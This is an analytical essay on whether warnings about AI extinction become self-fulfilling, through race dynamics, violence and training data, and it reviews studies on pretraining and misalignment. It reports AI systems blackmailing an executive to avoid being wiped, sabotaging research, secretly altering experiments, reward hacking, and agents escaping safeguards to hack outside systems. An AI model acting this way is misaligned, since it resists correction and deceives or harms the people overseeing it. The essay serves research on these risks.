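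The same companies also did much of the safety research, some of which belongs on both sides of the comparison. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train an AI system from people's judgments of its behavior. They meant it as a safety technique, and it did make models better behaved, but it also helped turn language models into a product that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use.

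*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, claims that Anthropic can make the total risk lower than it would be without the company. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy Anthropic's published safety methods, and they compete with it for staff. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

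Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race toward both better practices and superintelligence. If the best practices are still inadequate, as he thinks, that is a bad trade. Amodei says his company's record supports the strategy, but we can't tell from that record what other companies would have done without Anthropic.

From the evidence, I think worry about AI probably sped up its development somewhat, though not by itself. OpenAI's 2018 charter warned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. Yudkowsky had concluded that people should stop, but OpenAI's founders believed somebody else would build AGI anyway and concluded that they should get there first.

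### The missile gap

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race could do harm even if no race was under way, because people who think they are racing have less patience for safety and less interest in cooperating. They thought a real race would add to the dangers, as would a victory that gave one side too much power.

The best-known false race began after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. American officials and journalists warned of a "missile gap". By one intelligence estimate, the Soviets could have 500 long-range missiles within a few years, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy promised to close the gap in his 1960 campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped show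 that the Soviets had at most about 25 launchers. Historians now put the number at about four, fewer than the United States had.

The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. The Soviets tried to make up for their weakness by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war. They then built a long-range force to match the American one.

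The warning was not the only cause of the buildup. The Minuteman program began under President Eisenhower, who doubted that there was a gap, and Kennedy continued it after he knew there wasn't one. Air Force leaders had asked for several times as many missiles. But Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said in 1967 that the country wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. So the buildup would probably have been smaller without the scare, though nobody can estimate well how much smaller.

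Building missiles is an obvious response to a warning that the other side has more of them, but being the first to build an AI system that nobody can control offers no protection. Warnings of extinction push people to hurry only if they also expect a less careful rival to build the system, as Altman did in 2015. In his November essay, Amodei rejects a pause for a similar reason, that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He may be right, since competition in AI is real, unlike the missile gap. But this part of the argument most needs the kind of evidence that satellites provided about missiles.

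### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Less than an hour later, a man went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. According to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), officers found him with a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman.

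His public defender says he was having a mental health crisis and calls the case essentially a property crime, according to Infobae's *El sospechoso del ataque en la casa de Sam Altman* (2026). The district attorney insists he targeted Altman. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, so no court had yet tested the evidence.

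*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) argues that apocalyptic language may be making such violence worse, because people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and are more willing to support extreme acts. Before the attack, the suspect had said on a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams also describes the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it.

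Her article also gives a reason for doubt, a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be about 100 million adults, almost none of whom attack anyone, so the belief alone predicts very little. People can also turn to violence against technology without a theory about AI. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people between 1978 and 1995 because he considered industrial society a disaster.

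If the prosecutors' account is right, the suspect probably wouldn't have targeted Altman if he had never heard that AI might kill everyone. We can't tell from one case whether he would have chosen another target or none. FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reports that he had been active two years earlier on a forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the most powerful systems, but that nobody knows why he went from talk to violence. PauseAI condemned the attack and, according to Artvoice's *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI With Kerosene And A Hit List* (2026), banned him. Such groups might prevent some violence by giving frightened people something lawful to do.

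Neither Abrams nor Altman wants people to stop discussing the risks. Abrams says that AI leaders must be open about them and should stick to facts. Altman wrote after the attack that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". This is good advice, and speakers can follow it by giving a probability instead of announcing certain doom, and by saying what would lower that probability. But even a calm statement that AI might kill everyone is frightening, and people who believe it can't avoid causing fear unless they leave out the danger they want to describe.

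### Two disasters that didn't happen

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the warning. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

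In a 2009 simulation by NASA scientists, in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. That is a fair estimate of a world without controls, but not quite of a world without the 1974 warning, since the British team would probably have noticed the hole anyway. Chemists would then have had to start looking for the cause in 1985, with more CFCs already in the air.

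The Year 2000 problem is harder to judge. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900 and, for example, list a bank loan as a century overdue. Engineers warned of the problem in the 1990s, and companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. Little went wrong on January 1, 2000. In one of the few serious failures, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong assessments of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

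Many people later called the whole thing a false alarm, pointing out that Italy and Russia had prepared much less and came through about as well. But those countries relied less on computers, used software that its makers had already repaired for everyone, and could copy other people's fixes. Without the warnings, I think there would have been weeks of expensive failures in billing, payments and deliveries, but no collapse. Some of the $300 billion was probably wasted.

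A precaution that works removes the clearest evidence that it was needed. Suppose people think a warning has a 50% chance of being right, and that their preparations have a 90% chance of preventing the disaster if it is. If no disaster follows, their estimate of the chance that the danger was real should fall only from 50% to 47%. If they had done nothing and no disaster followed, it should fall to zero. An uneventful New Year's Day looks the same in both cases, so people who forget the preparations will treat it as much stronger evidence against the warning than it is. Ozone depletion didn't present this problem because scientists could measure both the chemicals and the ozone, and observe how one responded to the other.

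These two warnings worked under favorable conditions. Programmers knew exactly what was wrong with the dates and how to fix it, and nobody could dispute the deadline. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. AI resembles the ozone case only in having a small number of leading companies. People disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, and no company has a harmless substitute for superintelligence to sell. So the two cases refute the idea that dwelling on a danger generally brings it about, but they don't show that warnings about AI will succeed.

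### What the warnings of 2026 changed

By the summer of 2026, the people warning about AI could point to AI agents that had broken into outside computer systems. OpenAI slowed its training in August and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for success. Mills and Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safeguards.

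The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Days later, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which linked to an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. He wanted one because AI was speeding up its own development and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July could take over much of the internet. He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much from the weaker models of the time about controlling stronger ones. But he wrote that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

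He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits with their governments' help, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and OpenAI followed.

In late September, CBS News quoted President Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On September 29 he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or testing method.

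In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

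Some of these responses probably reduced danger. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them got around its safeguards to reach the internet. The model couldn't do that again during the pause. Anthropic used its delay to fix more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses and to move dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Those repairs make it harder to steal a model, regardless of the schedule.

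The warnings deserve only part of the credit. OpenAI's pauses followed its own agents' misbehavior, and embarrassment might have led the company to stop and find the fault even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Anthropic's delay is more likely to have been a response to warnings, although outsiders can't verify it. A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. It also notes that Anthropic listed the delay as a risk to investors in the documents it filed in October before selling shares to the public. The post accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in those documents would carry legal risk.

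The 14-day wait is closer to a gesture. Olle Häggström objects to it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), supposing that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which would total 12 to 18 months over six generations, within the year or two that he said would make a difference. These totals assume that each wait delays the next model by its full length, but Anthropic would keep using the new model for safety work during each wait and would itself decide which work counts as safety.

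Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, calls the November essay a step in the right direction. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

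The accord and the evaluators could succeed or fail. An auditor with real access might find what a company missed, but the accord lets each company choose its own auditor. Mowshowitz says the embedded evaluators have so far received less access than promised, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets. Anyone could check these commitments if the companies published what their evaluators asked to see and which of those requests the companies refused.

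Another of Washington's responses favored competition. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America leading the world (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities. But Trump wanted America to lead long before the September warnings, so they can hardly have caused the policy. The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which should make it less likely that either mistakes an accident for an attack.

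OpenAI's proposal could help with the problem behind the missile gap. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". It therefore plans to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and suggests using it to help set thresholds that no company may pass without adequate safeguards. Each company could see whether the others were holding back if all of them published their scores, but if only some did, companies might start competing over the scores too.

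### Whether the warnings are advertising

Carissa Véliz suspects that technology executives gain from their own predictions, and a frightening prediction also advertises the product's power. Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an article in the British magazine Prospect. He argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He complains that journalists hardly questioned Coxon's claims because they assumed that people who build AI must know best.

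The usual reply is that people with nothing to sell give the same warning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, Hinton called the figure "not unreasonable". Coxon also gave up his job. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, his book about the danger, in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

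This reply answers the charge that the warnings are a sales trick, but Ball's argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. He thinks the industry has come to believe its own myth. If so, a sincere resignation shows only how widely the myth has spread. But his argument has a similar weakness, since people can also believe a story because the evidence supports it.

Share prices offer a rough test of whether warnings pay. Anthropic's stock rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's November essay, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). A major index was adding the stock that day, which forced many funds to buy it, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise, though a gain looks bad for a company claiming to make a sacrifice. AI stocks fell during the September warnings, and neither movement is good evidence of why anyone spoke.

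Natasha Lennard argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) that talk of extinction, whether or not the executives believe it, is a convenient way to avoid addressing harms that AI already causes, such as pollution from data centers and the use of AI in war. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing when the executives spoke.

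If warnings of extinction crowded out other worries, though, several years of them should have reduced that opposition. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In experiments with more than 10,000 people, reading about AI catastrophes made participants more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation. People can hold several worries at once, but legislators have limited time, so one kind of bill could still displace another. Lennard's charge would be much stronger if someone found a bill on data centers or military AI that failed because its supporters had turned their attention to extinction risk.

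## Whether text about dangerous AI makes AI systems dangerous

Warnings about AI also end up in the text that developers use to train it. A new model learns from Amodei's essays, news reports about rogue agents and plot summaries of *The Terminator*. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that text describing misaligned AI makes the models trained on it less aligned. The effect would resemble a self-fulfilling prophecy among people, but it could arise just from the model learning a pattern in the text, without any fear of the prediction.

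### From a story to a habit

To predict text well, a model has to learn what different characters usually do, such as that detectives look for clues and that computers in thrillers tend to resist being switched off. A model can also learn behavior from plain statements. If many articles say that advanced AI systems deceive their developers, a model may behave that way in situations that look nothing like an article. Researchers call this out-of-context learning.

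The developer then tells the model that it is an AI assistant. The model is now predicting the words of an AI system, so what it has learned about AI systems in general affects what it writes.

Post-training overrides many of these expectations, most reliably in situations similar to those it covers. A model trained on thousands of medical questions and requests for bomb recipes has learned how the assistant should answer them. Suppose a company puts that model in charge of an email account, where it finds a message saying that another model will replace it. If nothing in post-training resembled this situation, the model may do what AI characters do in such scenes.

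The internal workings of models provide some evidence for this account. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that patterns of internal activity associated with character traits form early in pretraining. Researchers could take such a pattern from a half-trained model and use it to steer the finished assistant. This suggests that post-training builds the assistant out of characters the model had already learned, but it doesn't show which texts those characters came from.

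In March 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that he suspected a powerful model trained to predict a blog post about the bad goals of powerful models would be more likely to adopt such goals. He wanted AI companies to measure the effect and, if it was real, to change their training data quickly. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he says the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

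Some of the early evidence came from influence functions, a method of estimating which training texts contributed most to a particular output. When one model wrote that it would prefer to keep running, the text ranked most influential was a script featuring HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But Bronson Schoen, commenting on Turner's post, noticed that the second-ranked text was about an exhausted man facing a snake. A model can apparently learn about self-preservation from stories about people, so removing stories about HAL from the training data might not remove the behavior.

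Another commenter cited a case from Anthropic, which had published a paper about testing Claude in a fictional scenario where a chicken producer called Jones Foods was involved in its training. An early version of Claude 4 then sometimes referred to Jones Foods as if the story were true. Published safety research can therefore affect a model's behavior, at least when it describes that model by name, but this case doesn't show that general warnings make models worse.

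### A controlled test

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled study of the hypothesis. They trained several models from scratch, each small by current standards at 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, then from 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a final stage of pretraining called midtraining.

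The models differed in what they learned about AI. The baseline model got ordinary web text. For the second model, Tice and colleagues used keywords to filter out most text about AI. The third and fourth got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic text, such as news articles, research papers and stories written by other AI models. The AI systems in the third model's synthetic documents misbehaved, while those in the fourth's faced similar temptations and behaved well.

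Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Claude wrote the scenarios from existing material on AI safety, and based this one on a passage in *AI 2027*. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they tested whether the models would apply what they had learned to new situations.

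The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before and after all four went through the same post-training.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Matching questions, before | Other questions, before | Matching questions, after | Other questions, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
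| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Before post-training, the results partly support the hypothesis. The model that had learned little about AI made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline. Adding misaligned examples slightly increased misaligned choices on questions with matching documents, but made no difference on the others. Adding aligned examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions without matching documents.

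A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the baseline's 45% may reflect arbitrary answers as much as misalignment. The baseline also had the strongest tendency to pick whichever option came first. Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders, which pulls the score of such a model toward 50%. For example, if a model picked by position on half the questions and chose the misaligned action on 31% of the rest, it would score about 40%. Some of the gap between the baseline and the filtered model could therefore have little to do with alignment.

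### What post-training changed

Post-training used about two million example conversations, then pairs of better and worse answers. Afterward, the model that had learned from misaligned examples throughout pretraining did better than the baseline, with a rate of 27% compared with 35% (lower is better). The gap widened to 21% compared with 34% when the instructions told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

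Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. Similarly, it is easier to teach someone not to swear if they already know which words are swear words.

Removing text about AI left the finished model somewhat better than the baseline, and so did adding text about misaligned AI. These results should not both have occurred if models simply got worse the more they learned about bad AI. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so some of these differences could be due to chance, but the table shows no evidence that misaligned examples spread throughout pretraining do lasting harm.

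The results were different when Tice and colleagues added misaligned examples late in training. When they added them only during midtraining, the model chose the misaligned action on 67% of the matching questions before post-training and 45% afterwards. When they added them in an extra stage after midtraining, the figures were about 74% and 46%. Both models finished about ten points worse than the baseline, although they were trained on only about a tenth as much synthetic text as the model that got it throughout. Web text about AI is normally spread through pretraining, but developers save some of their best text for the end, and that could include long, well-written essays about how AI might go wrong.

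The models were too small to carry out a real deception, so the study measured which actions they chose rather than how they behaved. Post-training also left out reinforcement learning, which companies now use heavily, and its safety examples mostly concerned dangerous requests from users. It therefore left the kind of gap that the hypothesis requires. Tice and colleagues followed the post-training recipe of OLMo 3, an open model of about the same size. OLMo 3 chose the misaligned action on only 15% of the matching questions, even though it was not trained on their aligned documents. It differed from their models in several ways, including its pretraining data and its use of reinforcement learning, so it is unclear which difference led to the better result.

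### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes committed blackmail in a fictional test scenario. A model working as an email agent processed emails showing that an executive planned to wipe it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the plan.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations for Claude's behavior. Anthropic's training in good behavior might have accidentally encouraged blackmail. Claude might have drawn a bad lesson from other training, such as training meant to improve its abilities. Or the training in good behavior might not have covered situations like this one, leaving Claude to fall back on expectations from pretraining. The paper concluded that the third explanation was largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's training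 in good behavior had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the test gave Claude a goal and tools to act with.

Researchers found one clue by changing the AI's name in a related test, which gives an AI system the chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged the research much more often when the scenario gave it a different name. Safety training had attached good behavior to a character called Claude, so a different name may have made the model behave more like AI characters in general. But it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name.

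Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the expectations themselves by training a model on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

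Kutasov and colleagues think Claude "most likely" got its expectations about AI from science fiction, but they didn't test this by training a model without any, so they haven't established the popular claim that science fiction caused the blackmail. The success of the good stories doesn't show that bad stories were the cause. Claude could have learned about blackmail from crime novels or court reports, and the good stories might have helped anyway by showing how a character reasons under pressure.

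The evidence against the second explanation also has a gap. Kutasov and colleagues argue that if training had caused the blackmail, more training should have made Claude worse, but their models improved during reinforcement learning. That experiment used tasks that reward harmless behavior, so it doesn't rule out that training on other tasks, such as programming, contributed to the blackmail.

Ordinary post-training could also fix most of the problem, without removing novels or warnings about dangerous AI from the training data. On a set of tests that included blackmail, training Claude on examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, misbehavior fell to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a much smaller set of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma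 and Claude gives advice.

Passing these tests doesn't make an AI system trustworthy in general. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in new simulated scenarios and found several. For example, some models secretly changed an experiment they objected to, and some helped a businessman hide a payment from investors.

### How much later training can undo

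Critics have told the AI Futures Project that its scenario, *AI 2027*, could help cause the misalignment it describes. The project's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written before the study by Tice and colleagues, argues that post-training has far more influence than pretraining. For example, Claude seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, although most people who write on the internet care less about the subject and most fictional robots have other interests.

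The project expects post-training to become more influential as companies train models for longer on hard programming and mathematics problems. It fears that this training will produce systems that pursue success and treat rules as obstacles. If so, a model could become dangerous even if its training data contained no stories about dangerous AI.

AI Futures Project's main evidence is a 2025 experiment at Anthropic by Hu and colleagues on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. By the project's account, the researchers trained Claude on fake articles and blog posts. One set said that Claude cheats constantly, and the other said that it never does. Claude cheated more on a difficult task after training on the first set. But even simple post-training that addressed its behavior sharply reduced the cheating. More cheating remained after training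 that taught only the format of an answer.

The experiment shows that the effect is real and suggests that developers can remove most of it. But the documents were unusually likely to influence Claude, because they made claims about it by name and it learned from them in a separate stage of training, where a text has much more influence than it would among trillions of other tokens.

Tice and colleagues found that the effects lasted longer than this reply suggests. Their aligned documents and late misaligned documents both still made a large difference after training on two million conversations. The differences remained after they trained the finished models on another 1.9 million examples of programming and multiple-choice questions. Later training doesn't automatically erase the effects of earlier training, especially if it is about something else. This is consistent with the blackmail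 research, where expectations from pretraining mattered because safety training had left a gap, and filling the gap helped.

No independent team seems to have repeated the whole experiment, but several studies from 2026 offer evidence about how long such effects last. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments about values to about a tenth of their pretraining documents, then gave all their models the same post-training. In moral dilemmas, models that had seen the comments from the start of pretraining chose the risky action less often than models that had seen them only near the end. The difference was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for one with 3 billion parameters and five times as much training text. That trend counts against the idea that pretraining will matter less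 as models grow, although Minder and colleagues didn't increase post-training at the same time. The benefit also shrank when post-training didn't match the character introduced in pretraining.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, got a much less durable result. They used about 3,000 documents to teach a model with 8 billion parameters compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers, but the advantage disappeared after the model was trained on 5,000 unrelated examples. The effect may have faded because they used far less text than Tice and colleagues, or because they added it to a model that somebody else had already trained.

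A third study suggests that descriptions of people also affect how a model behaves. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of one model on documents that gave different accounts of why people use AI. The copy that learned that users mostly want to exploit others became less trusting and scored worse on a test of alignment. In a game where players send each other money and hope to get some back, it sent an average of 8 cents to a person with a record of cheating and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. Training on the misaligned-AI documents from Tice and colleagues didn't have the same effects. Reports about fraudsters who use chatbots could therefore influence a model even if the AI in them does nothing wrong. But Kumar and colleagues trained a finished model on their documents, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary post-training would remove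 the effect.

### Better training data or fewer warnings

AI Futures Project also argues that one more text makes a negligible difference, and the controlled study supports this. Tice and colleagues added more than 5 billion tokens of misaligned examples, as much text as 125,000 reports of 30,000 words (about 40,000 tokens) each. The examples did no measurable lasting harm when they were spread through pretraining.

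The argument works for one author but not for everyone who writes about AI taken together, since the keyword filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining text. It would also be weaker if a fixed amount of text could influence a model regardless of how much other text the model was trained on. Tice and colleagues leave that question open.

AI Futures Project recommends that developers curate their training data, since nobody could get the whole world to stop discussing the subject. Turner largely agrees. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, expected others to use the hypothesis as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who warned about AI, so he asked Turner to say explicitly that people should still be able to discuss misalignment. Turner at first thought such a disclaimer was too defensive and said that the harm from public discussion was an empirical question. He then added one, advising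 people to intervene on AI training rather than on human conversations. He doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of tokens, although he also thought that much speculation about doom was misleading and low-quality.

Martin Randall, another commenter on Turner's post, pointed out that silence about misaligned AI would be the better policy only if no text about it already existed. Such text has existed since at least 1968, when *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out. If it is harmless to models, nobody needs to stop writing it. If it is harmful, developers need to know, and they can find out only if somebody discusses misaligned AI.

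Filtering also has a drawback. Some researchers hope to use AI systems to help make more powerful ones safe, and a system that had never encountered the idea of deceptive AI would be less useful for this. Turner answers that filtering isn't meant to hide the idea, because a model can learn what deception is without being taught by thousands of examples that AI systems deceive people.

Adding training documents about aligned AI seems more promising than removing those about dangerous AI. In the controlled study, adding aligned documents worked much better than filtering alone, and doing both brought little further benefit after post-training. The added documents modestly lowered average scores on tests of ability, by 2 to 4 percentage points.

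It is less clear what the good examples should look like. Tice and colleagues found that fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind AI companion, worked much less well than documents about AI systems making difficult decisions. Anthropic's stories did help, but Anthropic used larger models and its stories gave the reasons for the characters' choices. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories mattered.

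Good examples also give only limited protection. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as giving harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. When Tice and colleagues trained their models this way, the aligned examples from pretraining gave no consistent protection. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers used about 56,000 documents to teach the model that reward hacking, or cheating on tests, was compatible with being aligned because it helps developers find faults in their tests. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to cheat without becoming worse in other ways, but the documents did not prevent the wider misalignment.

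### Separating warnings from everything else

None of these experiments shows that warnings in particular make models worse. The filter in Tice and colleagues' study removed any document that mentioned HAL 9000, OpenAI, a safety organization or a technical term such as "large language model". It also removed documents that combined a word such as "robot" with a word such as "dangerous". The deleted texts included a news report about a public discussion of military AI ethics and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on networking. The filtered model might have done better because it had not seen the fiction, the news, the warnings or even the ordinary technical writing that the filter removed.

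The synthetic documents also differed from typical warnings. The misaligned ones described AI systems choosing to do something bad and explained why, while a warning usually says that an AI system might do this, that it would be terrible and that people should prevent it. The aligned documents were often closer to warnings, because the AI in them considered the harmful action before rejecting it. If merely mentioning the danger caused the harm, the aligned documents should not have worked so well.

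A better experiment would train six kinds of model on the filtered text. One would get no additional text about AI. The others would get equal amounts of neutral technical writing, news about AI incidents, stories about treacherous AI, warnings from safety researchers, or the same warnings followed by a description of how a well-behaved AI system would act. The news, stories and warnings should cover the same situations, so that any differences between those models come from the kind of text, not its subject. Kumar and colleagues used this method, writing four versions of every document about AI users.

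Researchers should add the text throughout pretraining at roughly the rate it appears on the web, then repeat the experiment with larger amounts and with text added only near the end. All the models would need the same modern post-training, including reinforcement learning. The tests should have the models act with tools in unfamiliar situations, because models that had already seen the safety literature might score better or worse on questions based on it. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train, so training three models of each of the six kinds would cost about $630,000 at that size. Larger models would cost much more, but a major AI company could afford them.

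The most important comparison would be between the finished models trained on warnings and those trained on neutral writing about AI. If the first group behaved worse, critics of the warnings would have their first direct evidence for this version of their claim. If only the stories did harm, developers could filter out the fiction and keep the safety research. If warnings did harm alone but not when followed by a good example, developers could add such examples to their training data without asking anyone to stop publishing warnings.
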